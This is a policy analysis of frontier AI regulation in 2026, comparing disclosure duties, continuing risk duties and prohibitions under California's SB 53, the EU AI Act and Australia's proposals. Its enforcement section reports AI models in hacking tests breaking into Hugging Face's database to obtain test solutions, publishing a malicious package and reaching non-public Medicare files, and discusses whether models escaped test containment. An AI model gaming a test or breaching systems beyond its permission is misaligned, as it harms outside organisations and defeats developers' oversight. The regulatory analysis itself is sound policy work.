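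The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts about their shares and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison explains the law's form well but also exposes a weakness. Investors who ignore a bad disclosure lose their own money, but people killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model, and could not have protected themselves by reading its developer's framework.

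Singer, Bateman and colleagues give a different reason for starting with disclosure in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence that the state can use to write better rules later. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, even a weak framework has some value, because publishing it shows legislators where a minimum is needed. That benefit depends on legislators acting before the harm occurs.

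### The case for duties

Coglianese and Crum give the fullest defence of continuing duties. They compare fixed rules to road guardrails, which work because engineers know where the road goes. They argue that AI systems "travel" on too many roads, and that the roads keep moving. They would instead put AI on a leash, which allows some freedom of movement but needs a person holding the other end.

Part of their argument is that AI systems vary widely, whereas regulation works by generalising and so needs a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for well-understood reasons. AI systems differ in design, training data and use, and a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists more than 1,000 associated risks. A regulator could reasonably make an AI-assisted car brake pass the same test as any other brake, but no comparable test exists for a model that writes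 software, summarises medical research and chats with teenagers. Its possible harmful outputs are too numerous to list, and an outsider often cannot monitor them.

Coglianese and Crum also point out that regulators know less than developers do. Their example is a self-driving test car that hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. A rule-writer would have had trouble predicting that failure. Coglianese and Crum suggest that if a regulator or outside auditor had reviewed the company's safety plan, the reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing, which could have prevented the crash.

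Rapid change in AI strengthens the argument for a continuing duty, since a duty to look for new risks still applies when a new technique appears. The duty can also vary in strictness. Coglianese and Crum would require closer monitoring, fuller disclosure or even official approval of the safety plan for systems with a bad record or a wider range of possible harms.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to make them look for risks and report them. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should have to bear, so one can accept nearly everything Coglianese and Crum argue about finding risks and still want someone else to set the limit on acceptable risk.

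### Companies or models

A lawmaker who chooses a duty must also decide what triggers it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act base the trigger on the computing power used to train a model and add a revenue test for the heaviest obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base it on the company, for example by covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI.

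They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly have missed it. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A company might leave out failed training runs, or the computing it used to generate artificial training data, while a rival included both. If a large AI system discovers a better design and the company uses that design to train a small but powerful model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the large system's computing also counts.

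Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. An assessor who tested each model alone might pass both, even though together they could help someone make a weapon.

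Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to watch for attacks and fix weaknesses.

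Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also simplify reporting. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals, and again when they make a major decision that could create serious risk, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

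A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They concede that they do not have a very good answer if the ability to help make biological weapons spreads well beyond the leading developers to models from smaller companies. In that case, they think a company-based duty would still be needed at the frontier but would not be enough.

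Model-based laws also have trouble defining which models they cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of "frontier" burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. To address this problem, SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. The department must aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify, which may favour definitions based on computing and spending over those based on capabilities.

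Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, objects to placing too much of the burden on developers, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI is just as important. Hospitals and banks know things about their own work that a model developer does not, but they can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that duties on users can spread very widely. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

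### Paper compliance

The most common objection to continuing duties is that companies will produce the right documents without changing what they do. For example, executives might set a release date in January, and the safety team might write a 200-page assessment in March that concludes the date is fine. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms can "go through the motions" in this way when nobody supervises them.

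Their answer is auditing, by regulators or third parties with access to information about how a company trained and runs its systems. A good auditor would look beyond the 200 pages, and could compare the date of the assessment with the date of the release decision and ask whether a bad test result had ever delayed a product or led to a new safeguard. Written plans help even if the company wrote them cynically, because an employee who sees the company ignore them can report a specific broken promise.

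Auditing works less well if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which covers his testimony, also reports that a state panel proposed in November 2026 that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Licensing would remove incompetent auditors, but companies could still choose lenient ones, so assignment matters more for independence. Coglianese and Crum can point to other industries where planning duties have reduced harm, but AI auditing is too new to have a record of its own.

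### Weak limits and unclear breaches

Even an honest audit can't fix a framework that requires too little of the developer. A company under pressure from competitors might, for example, define its highest tier so that its next model falls just below it.

One reply is that publication exposes weak limits to researchers, journalists and rival companies. That may embarrass a company whose framework is much weaker than the others, but it does nothing if all the companies weaken their frameworks together. The EU's answer is stronger because the Commission can reject a company's limits as inadequate, although it must then prove its case without a fixed standard.

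A more direct solution is for the state to set the minimum. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not law, include baseline standards that the state would write and independent testers would check throughout training and use. These standards would change the kind of rule involved, because a minimum such as "no release if a beginner can use the model to make a listed pathogen" is a prohibition with a test. Someone would have to keep both the prohibition and the test up to date. Duties would still be useful for finding risks that the minimum did not mention.

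Critics also object that a continuing duty, unlike a speed limit, has no clear point of breach. Suppose a company's tests in March show that a model has become slightly better at planning cyberattacks. A researcher warns of a serious problem in April, managers order new safeguards in May, and the safeguards arrive in July. The company was arguably too slow, but it would be hard to name the day it broke the law.

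Defenders of continuing duties can reply that modern ones include many specific requirements. A company commits a breach that can be dated if it has no framework, reports an incident late, makes a false statement about testing or, under the EU Code, decides to release a model without having found its risks acceptable. But these requirements mostly concern procedure, and a company could meet every deadline while responding too slowly to the researcher's warning.

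Lawmakers could also shift the burden of proof to companies. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that under the California proposals companies would have to demonstrate that they comply, and a court could make this a condition of developing further models. The state could ask a company to show that its safeguards are adequate now, without having to identify the day in April or May when delay became unlawful. The company would need to know what counts as adequate proof, so the state would have to write its baseline standards first.

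## How the first duties have been enforced

In July 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents were the first test of the EU's duties for the most capable models, which had by then applied for almost a year. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, because its power to enforce these duties did not begin until 2 August.

### The break-ins

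On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and they had entered Hugging Face's production database to get the test's solutions. In the following week OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed passwords to enter a few accounts on other services.

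Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest incidents dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

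A third case occurred in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health spending got into non-public files on a government site for Medicare statistics. The case did not involve a hacking test. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

### Whether the EU duty to report applied

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, so they must report a serious security breach within five days.

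Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

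Both accounts may be right. A confidential notice to the AI Office would not reach members of Parliament, so Benifei and the public could still have heard first from the blog post. Whether the companies reported on time is less clear. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 29 July, the day before it published. The officials said they had heard before publication, but did not say on which day.

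The two companies may also have had no duty to report. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the incident, since OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model, and that the reporting duty applies only to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

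The weak point in this argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that the model's provider therefore had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, also concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same, and the case for a duty to report could have been much weaker.

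Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, takes the broader view that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act gives this view some support by requiring a company to notify the Commission about a very large model before releasing it. But OpenAI says that it never intended to release its prototype. On a narrow reading of the Act, a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house indefinitely, and the reporting duty would never apply to it. The Court of Justice can settle the question only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it.

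A later incident also showed that officials can't always tell whether a company has breached a reporting duty from the absence of a report alone. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a newly discovered security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Whether the missing report was a breach depends on whether the incident was "serious", and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

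### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and the legal news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Virkkunen said on 26 August, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The same day, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation that the requests had gone out. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens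 of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

The legal basis is Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to assess whether it complies. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The letters covered two subjects. According to Euractiv and Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or had not answered informal enquiries. The AI Office could have identified these companies without technical expertise, by checking who had published a summary.

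The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Officials could not answer these questions by looking at a website, and they will need expert judgement to assess the answers.

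Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains the term using the Act's rules on AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under those rules, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer.

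For models, Article 91 makes no such distinction, and the provider "shall supply" the information. In practice, the Commission seems to work in two steps here as well. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one. A developer that wanted to delay could probably ignore the first request without being fined, though it would draw attention to itself.

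By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests for information. Such requests are only a preliminary step, although Euronews described this as an investigation. As of mid-October the Commission had announced no finding of breach and no fine.

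### California's confidential reports

California's SB 53 also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but it probably did not require them to report the summer's incidents. Most of the incidents that the law makes reportable involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and nobody was hurt. The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developers, but it makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

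OpenAI could argue that its models found a technical flaw and deceived nobody. The state could reply that a model that leaves a sealed test environment to get the answers is evading its developer's controls, and that the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Neither argument is clearly right. The EU's looser term, "serious incident", would be easier to apply to such an event.

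Outsiders also cannot tell whether either company filed a report unless the company or the state says so, because the Act keeps these reports out of the public records. Safety frameworks are public, so a watchdog group could more easily accuse a company of breaking its framework than of failing to report, although the group would still need evidence of what the company had done internally.

Singer and colleagues, whose study is meant to guide the Act's implementation, note that unauthorised access to outside databases has gone from a hypothetical risk to a documented one. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. To cover the summer's break-ins, the list would probably have to include unauthorised access even when no one is injured.

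### Australia's review and new rules

Australia had no duty of this kind. OpenAI discovered the June intrusion in August, while checking its models for misaligned activity, and emailed a general address at a government agency on 10 September. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, and that the prime minister and other ministers heard of it only after that. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, a week before the company first formally notified the government.

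Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, complained that OpenAI's report was slow, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. But no law set a deadline, listed the contents or named a recipient. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

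The government ordered a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department, and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review recommended considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. Other recommendations concerned protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and criminal penalties for serious misconduct.

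The same day the government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

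The Australian government has proposed continuing duties much like those in the EU, and possibly a criminal offence as well, although a lawmaker could have described the Medicare intrusion in one sentence and banned it. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Many difficult details are still undecided, including which companies count as frontier developers, what makes a risk "serious" and how fast "rapidly" is.

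The government also has to decide how to treat a company when its prompt incident report provides evidence against it. A parliamentary committee had recommended limiting the use of such reports in enforcement. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement did not mention this, although the accepted recommendations include exploring similar protections. If every report could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly.

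### What the duties achieved

The table compares how the authorities learned of each incident.

| Incident | Legal duty to report | When the developer knew | When the authority heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | EU: yes, unless the testing exemption applies | By 21 July | Before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, according to the Commission |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | EU: same dispute | 24 July | Before publication on 30 July, according to the Commission |
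| RubyGems (OpenAI) | EU: yes, if "serious" | Not public | AI Office aware by 18 September, without a formal report |
| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | Australia: none | August | 10 September, through a general inbox |

The comparison favours duties. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident before its own announcement, while the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare intrusion until at least ten days, and possibly more than a month, after OpenAI had found it. But OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the Hugging Face incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and contacted the police, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare intrusion. The RubyGems case also shows that a company can skip the formal report even where a duty may apply.

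The AI Office's questions are better evidence for the value of duties. The AI Act contains no rule on how to seal off a test environment, and its drafters did not have to predict that a model would attack a website to cheat in a test. The general duty to secure models and reduce risk allowed officials to ask about containment three weeks after their powers began. When the documents the companies had volunteered proved insufficient, the AI Office could demand more and threaten a fine for misleading answers. Australian officials had no comparable power over AI developers.

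However, the letters came after the damage and the most urgent repairs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By 28 July OpenAI had shut down the prototype. It had also tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Both companies acted before the Commission could have ordered them to. The duty to reduce systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and had not prevented any of the incidents.

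OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A continuing duty is supposed to make a company act on such signs. If Article 55 covered the test, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI responded adequately to the warning signs, and developers would learn far more about their duty from a decision on that question than from a dispute over a late report. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. That six-month period ends at the beginning of February 2027. So far the duties have given the authorities information they might not otherwise have had, but have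 not led to a ruling on whether anyone's safeguards were good enough.

### What a ban on unauthorised access would have added

Most countries already prohibit entering a computer without permission. These laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly, and such a person is hard to find in the summer's cases. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Australian officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The federal police did not open an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

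The law could also have prohibited developers from letting their AI systems enter someone else's computer without the owner's permission, regardless of intent and even during testing. OpenAI could not then have relied on lack of intent or a testing exemption as a defence. The breach would also have been easy to prove, since OpenAI's own announcement contained nearly everything a regulator would have needed. The Commission could have spent its time deciding on a penalty instead of arguing about Article 2(8).

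Some of the other cases would have been harder to classify. The agent in Australia collected a lot of public information before it reached files that were not public, and a court might have to decide where permission ended. Anthropic's model put a harmful package in a public library, and the affected computers then downloaded it themselves. A ban could cover this only if its drafters had anticipated it.

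A ban would not have helped anyone notice the break-ins. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search, and an automatic fine for each intrusion would have given it a reason not to, as Ramakrishnan thinks liability does. A ban would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor tests and report what they reveal, with lower penalties for companies that voluntarily report their own incidents.

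Australia's review suggested an offence between a strict ban and a general duty. A company would commit a crime if it developed a model that engages in harmful activity and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could start from an identifiable event, such as a break-in, and a careful company would have a defence. But prosecutors would also have to show what reasonable containment required at the time, for models able to find flaws that no human had yet discovered. The AI Office must answer much the same question before it can judge the replies to its letters.

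## How prohibitions work and who detects a breach

A ban on AI systems breaking into computers would forbid an outcome, so nobody could enforce it until a break-in had happened. Lawmakers who want to act sooner have to forbid something that comes before the harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts prohibitions by whether they target a capability (what a system can do), a use (what people do with it) or an outcome (the harm that follows).

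A capability ban on voice-cloning software might forbid selling any program that can copy a person's voice from a ten-second recording. An inspector could test the program before it went on sale. A use ban might allow the program but forbid cloning a voice without the speaker's consent, and the authorities could act only after someone had done so. If the law banned only causing a financial loss with a cloned voice, no case could begin until a victim had lost money.

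The capability ban acts earlier than the use ban, but it would also take the program away from people the use ban wouldn't affect, such as someone who is losing their voice to an illness and wants to keep a copy of it.

| Target | Earliest enforcement | Main evidence | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Before release | A test of the system | The developer or an outside tester |
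| Use | Once someone misuses the system | Records of what the user did | The person affected, or a platform |
| Outcome | After the harm | The harm and its cause | The victim |

Some bans fall between these categories. The EU forbids companies from putting certain AI systems on the market, so a company breaks the law as soon as it sells one, even if no customer has used it.

### The case for bans

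Some products, such as child abuse image generators, have no acceptable version. Requiring a risk management plan from the maker of one would imply that a well-managed generator could stay on sale. A ban avoids that implication. It also saves the regulator work, because the legislature decides once that nobody may sell such a product, and the regulator does not have to reassess each company's safeguards whenever the technology changes.

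A narrow ban also gives clear notice. Anyone planning, funding or programming an app that undresses people in photographs can learn without a lawyer that the EU forbids it. This clarity answers most of the objection that vague duties are unfair, and it makes a breach easier to prove.

People outside the regulator can also act on a clear ban. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's image ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. An app store can remove every app advertised for undressing people, without studying how each developer manages risk. It could not remove every app whose developer had failed to "mitigate systemic risk", because it would have no way to identify them.

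The last argument is that governments that would never agree on what counts as good risk management may still agree to forbid one thing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, describes such prohibitions as the "lowest common denominator" for rival powers. In 2024, for instance, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government can easily explain such a prohibition to its own officials and to its rival.

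These advantages depend on how the prohibition is worded and on someone noticing a breach. The EU's image ban is a useful case because it is new, has wide support and deals with a harm that almost everyone condemns.

### Grok and the origins of the EU image ban

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into the social network X. New image-editing tools let users make obscene images of innocent people. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), regulators investigated Grok for producing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, often of women and minors. X announced new limits on the tool after a public backlash, and several countries restricted access to X over such deepfakes, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

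JURIST adds that people have cited Grok as a reason to monitor safety controls continuously. This counts against the hope that a ban will make supervision unnecessary. The trouble came from an update to a product already on sale, so an inspector who checked Grok only at launch would have missed it.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not ban such systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026, and that the Parliament added an equivalent one at the same time. The final text sets out the circumstances that trigger the ban in more detail than either version.

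In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, said that it had secured "an outright ban" on nudification apps. Sadia Berdaï, an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority, has said that the law does not totally prohibit the technology. Both are right, because the law treats two kinds of product differently.

### What the text forbids

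The ban in point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

A new paragraph, 1a, then limits both points. A provider breaches the ban in only two situations:

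- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- users could foreseeably get such material from the system again and again (the legal term is "reproducible") without altering it much, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably stop this and correct misuse once the provider sees it or someone reports it.

Organisations that use a system breach the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material with it. The Act's definition of a user excludes people acting for purely personal reasons, so a teenager who uses a system at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate would probably not breach the ban, though criminal law may still apply.

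The European Union's recitals describe the forbidden images in detail. They list the body parts concerned, exclude cartoons and physically impossible bodies, and require a credible likeness of the person's face, voice or body. Making an existing nude photograph more explicit is a breach, but changing its background is not.

This precision gives providers clear notice, but it leaves gaps. Fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie spread widely in 2026, and political opponents passed them off as real. The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, so an app that made only such pictures would apparently be legal, however humiliating they were.

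### A prohibition that contains a duty

The law works as a prohibition should when an app's purpose is to digitally undress people. The provider cannot defend itself by showing that it has good filters or a careful risk assessment, and an inspector can often establish the purpose from the app's name, advertising and menus.

For a general-purpose image tool, paragraph 1a turns most of the ban back into a duty. The recitals describe the ban as proportionate partly because, for systems with other purposes, it is "limited to requiring providers to implement" reasonable and adequate safeguards. Their examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Because providers must also correct misuse as they learn of it, the duty lasts as long as they offer the tool. William Fry infers from the list that a provider would struggle to show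 adequacy if it relied only on terms of use that forbid such images.

The text is also unclear about how well the safeguards have to work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the images, but the recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would greatly reduce that likelihood, but the tool would still produce 10,000 images if users made a million attempts. The provider would cite the recital to defend this filter against victims who cite the article.

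The duty is still much narrower than the one in Article 55. The legislature has named the harm, so the provider does not have to identify it and cannot define its own tiers of acceptable risk. An official who examines the safeguards knows what they are meant to stop. The provider can also breach the ban before anyone is hurt, by releasing a tool that foreseeably makes such images and has no proper safeguards.

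If the ban had applied when Grok's new editing tools appeared, the case against xAI would have been fairly strong. Once many users were making the images, xAI could hardly have denied that they were foreseeable and reproducible, so the dispute would have been about safeguards. The Commission could have cited the later limits as evidence that better protection had been possible from the start. xAI could have replied that it corrected the misuse when people reported it, as the law requires. To settle this, officials would have needed to know what xAI had tested before the update and how quickly it reacted afterwards.

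### Who enforces the image ban

TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* names national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, as the primary enforcers. They would normally handle a small undressing app that a company built on someone else's model.

The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok would come under EU supervision on both grounds. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

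For an AI system inside a large platform, officials are supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires. But they may use information from an investigation under that law to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If X gave the Commission an internal report about failing filters in a Digital Services Act case and didn't agree to its reuse, the AI Office would presumably have to obtain the report again under its own powers.

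Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, so officials don't have to watch every image tool. The AI Office has a complaint form for the systems it supervises. Complaints should work well against apps that advertise openly, but they work less well for a victim who finds a fake image of herself online and cannot tell which system made it, or who never learns that the image exists.

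Some advocates think the ban still leaves victims with too much to prove. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that it protects only identifiable people, so victims may have to prove that a name, a face or some other feature identifies them. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. The law partly addresses this. According to the recitals, a system intended for making sexual images of real people should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A provider without one would struggle to claim that its users had permission.

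The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027. They supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited practices, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news report. For at least the first five weeks of the ban, providers of general-purpose tools therefore risk fines of up to 7% of turnover with only a draft to guide them. They most need to know how often a forbidden image must appear in testing to count as "reproducible", how quickly they must fix a reported weakness, and what the law requires of a developer who has published a model and can no longer control the copies.

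In the same Romanian report, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, argues that removing or labelling such images once the harm is done is not enough, which is a good argument for acting against the tools themselves. She also promised to hold providers to account if they did not make sufficient efforts. That remark only makes sense for general-purpose tools, where the ban is in practice a duty, because the seller of an undressing app breaks the law however much effort it makes.

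### Bans in twenty jurisdictions

The EU at least specifies who enforces its ban and gives victims a way to complain. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries and territories, plus the EU, to find out how common this is. The sample includes the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. It excludes the United States and China because the study concerns places without their own frontier developer.

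Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, national strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They worked from the original texts, with help from AI models, and found 101 that qualified. They recorded each relevant provision separately and noted when a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

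Of the 127 prohibitions in the texts, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Most can therefore take effect only after someone has misused a system or caused harm. The capability bans could in principle stop a model before release, but only about a fifth of them are legally binding, compared with about half of the use bans.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not address who would notice a breach. Of the rest, over half rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself, and another 30% do not name who should do the monitoring. Only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore.

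Absolute bans are the least likely to name a detection mechanism, and 27 of 39 name none. The study's figures imply that about half of the other prohibitions also name none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity. Conditional bans, which allow exceptions, tend to appear in regulatory laws that already provide for supervision. In the EU, about 90% of the prohibitions are conditional, and most name a way to detect breaches. A conditional ban may therefore be easier to enforce than an absolute one, because someone has the job of enforcing it.

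The researchers recorded what the texts provide for and did not observe whether anyone carries it out, so these numbers don't measure enforcement. A prohibition that names no detection mechanism may still be well policed. A law against murder, for example, doesn't specify who will detect a killing, but the police investigate murders anyway.

The study also counted guidance and unpassed bills alongside statutes, and usually made one record for each section of a text, so a long law counts for more than a short one. It used jurisdictions chosen to cover a range of regions and types, and warns against generalising from them. It excluded military and national security rules, so it may have missed some bans on weapons.

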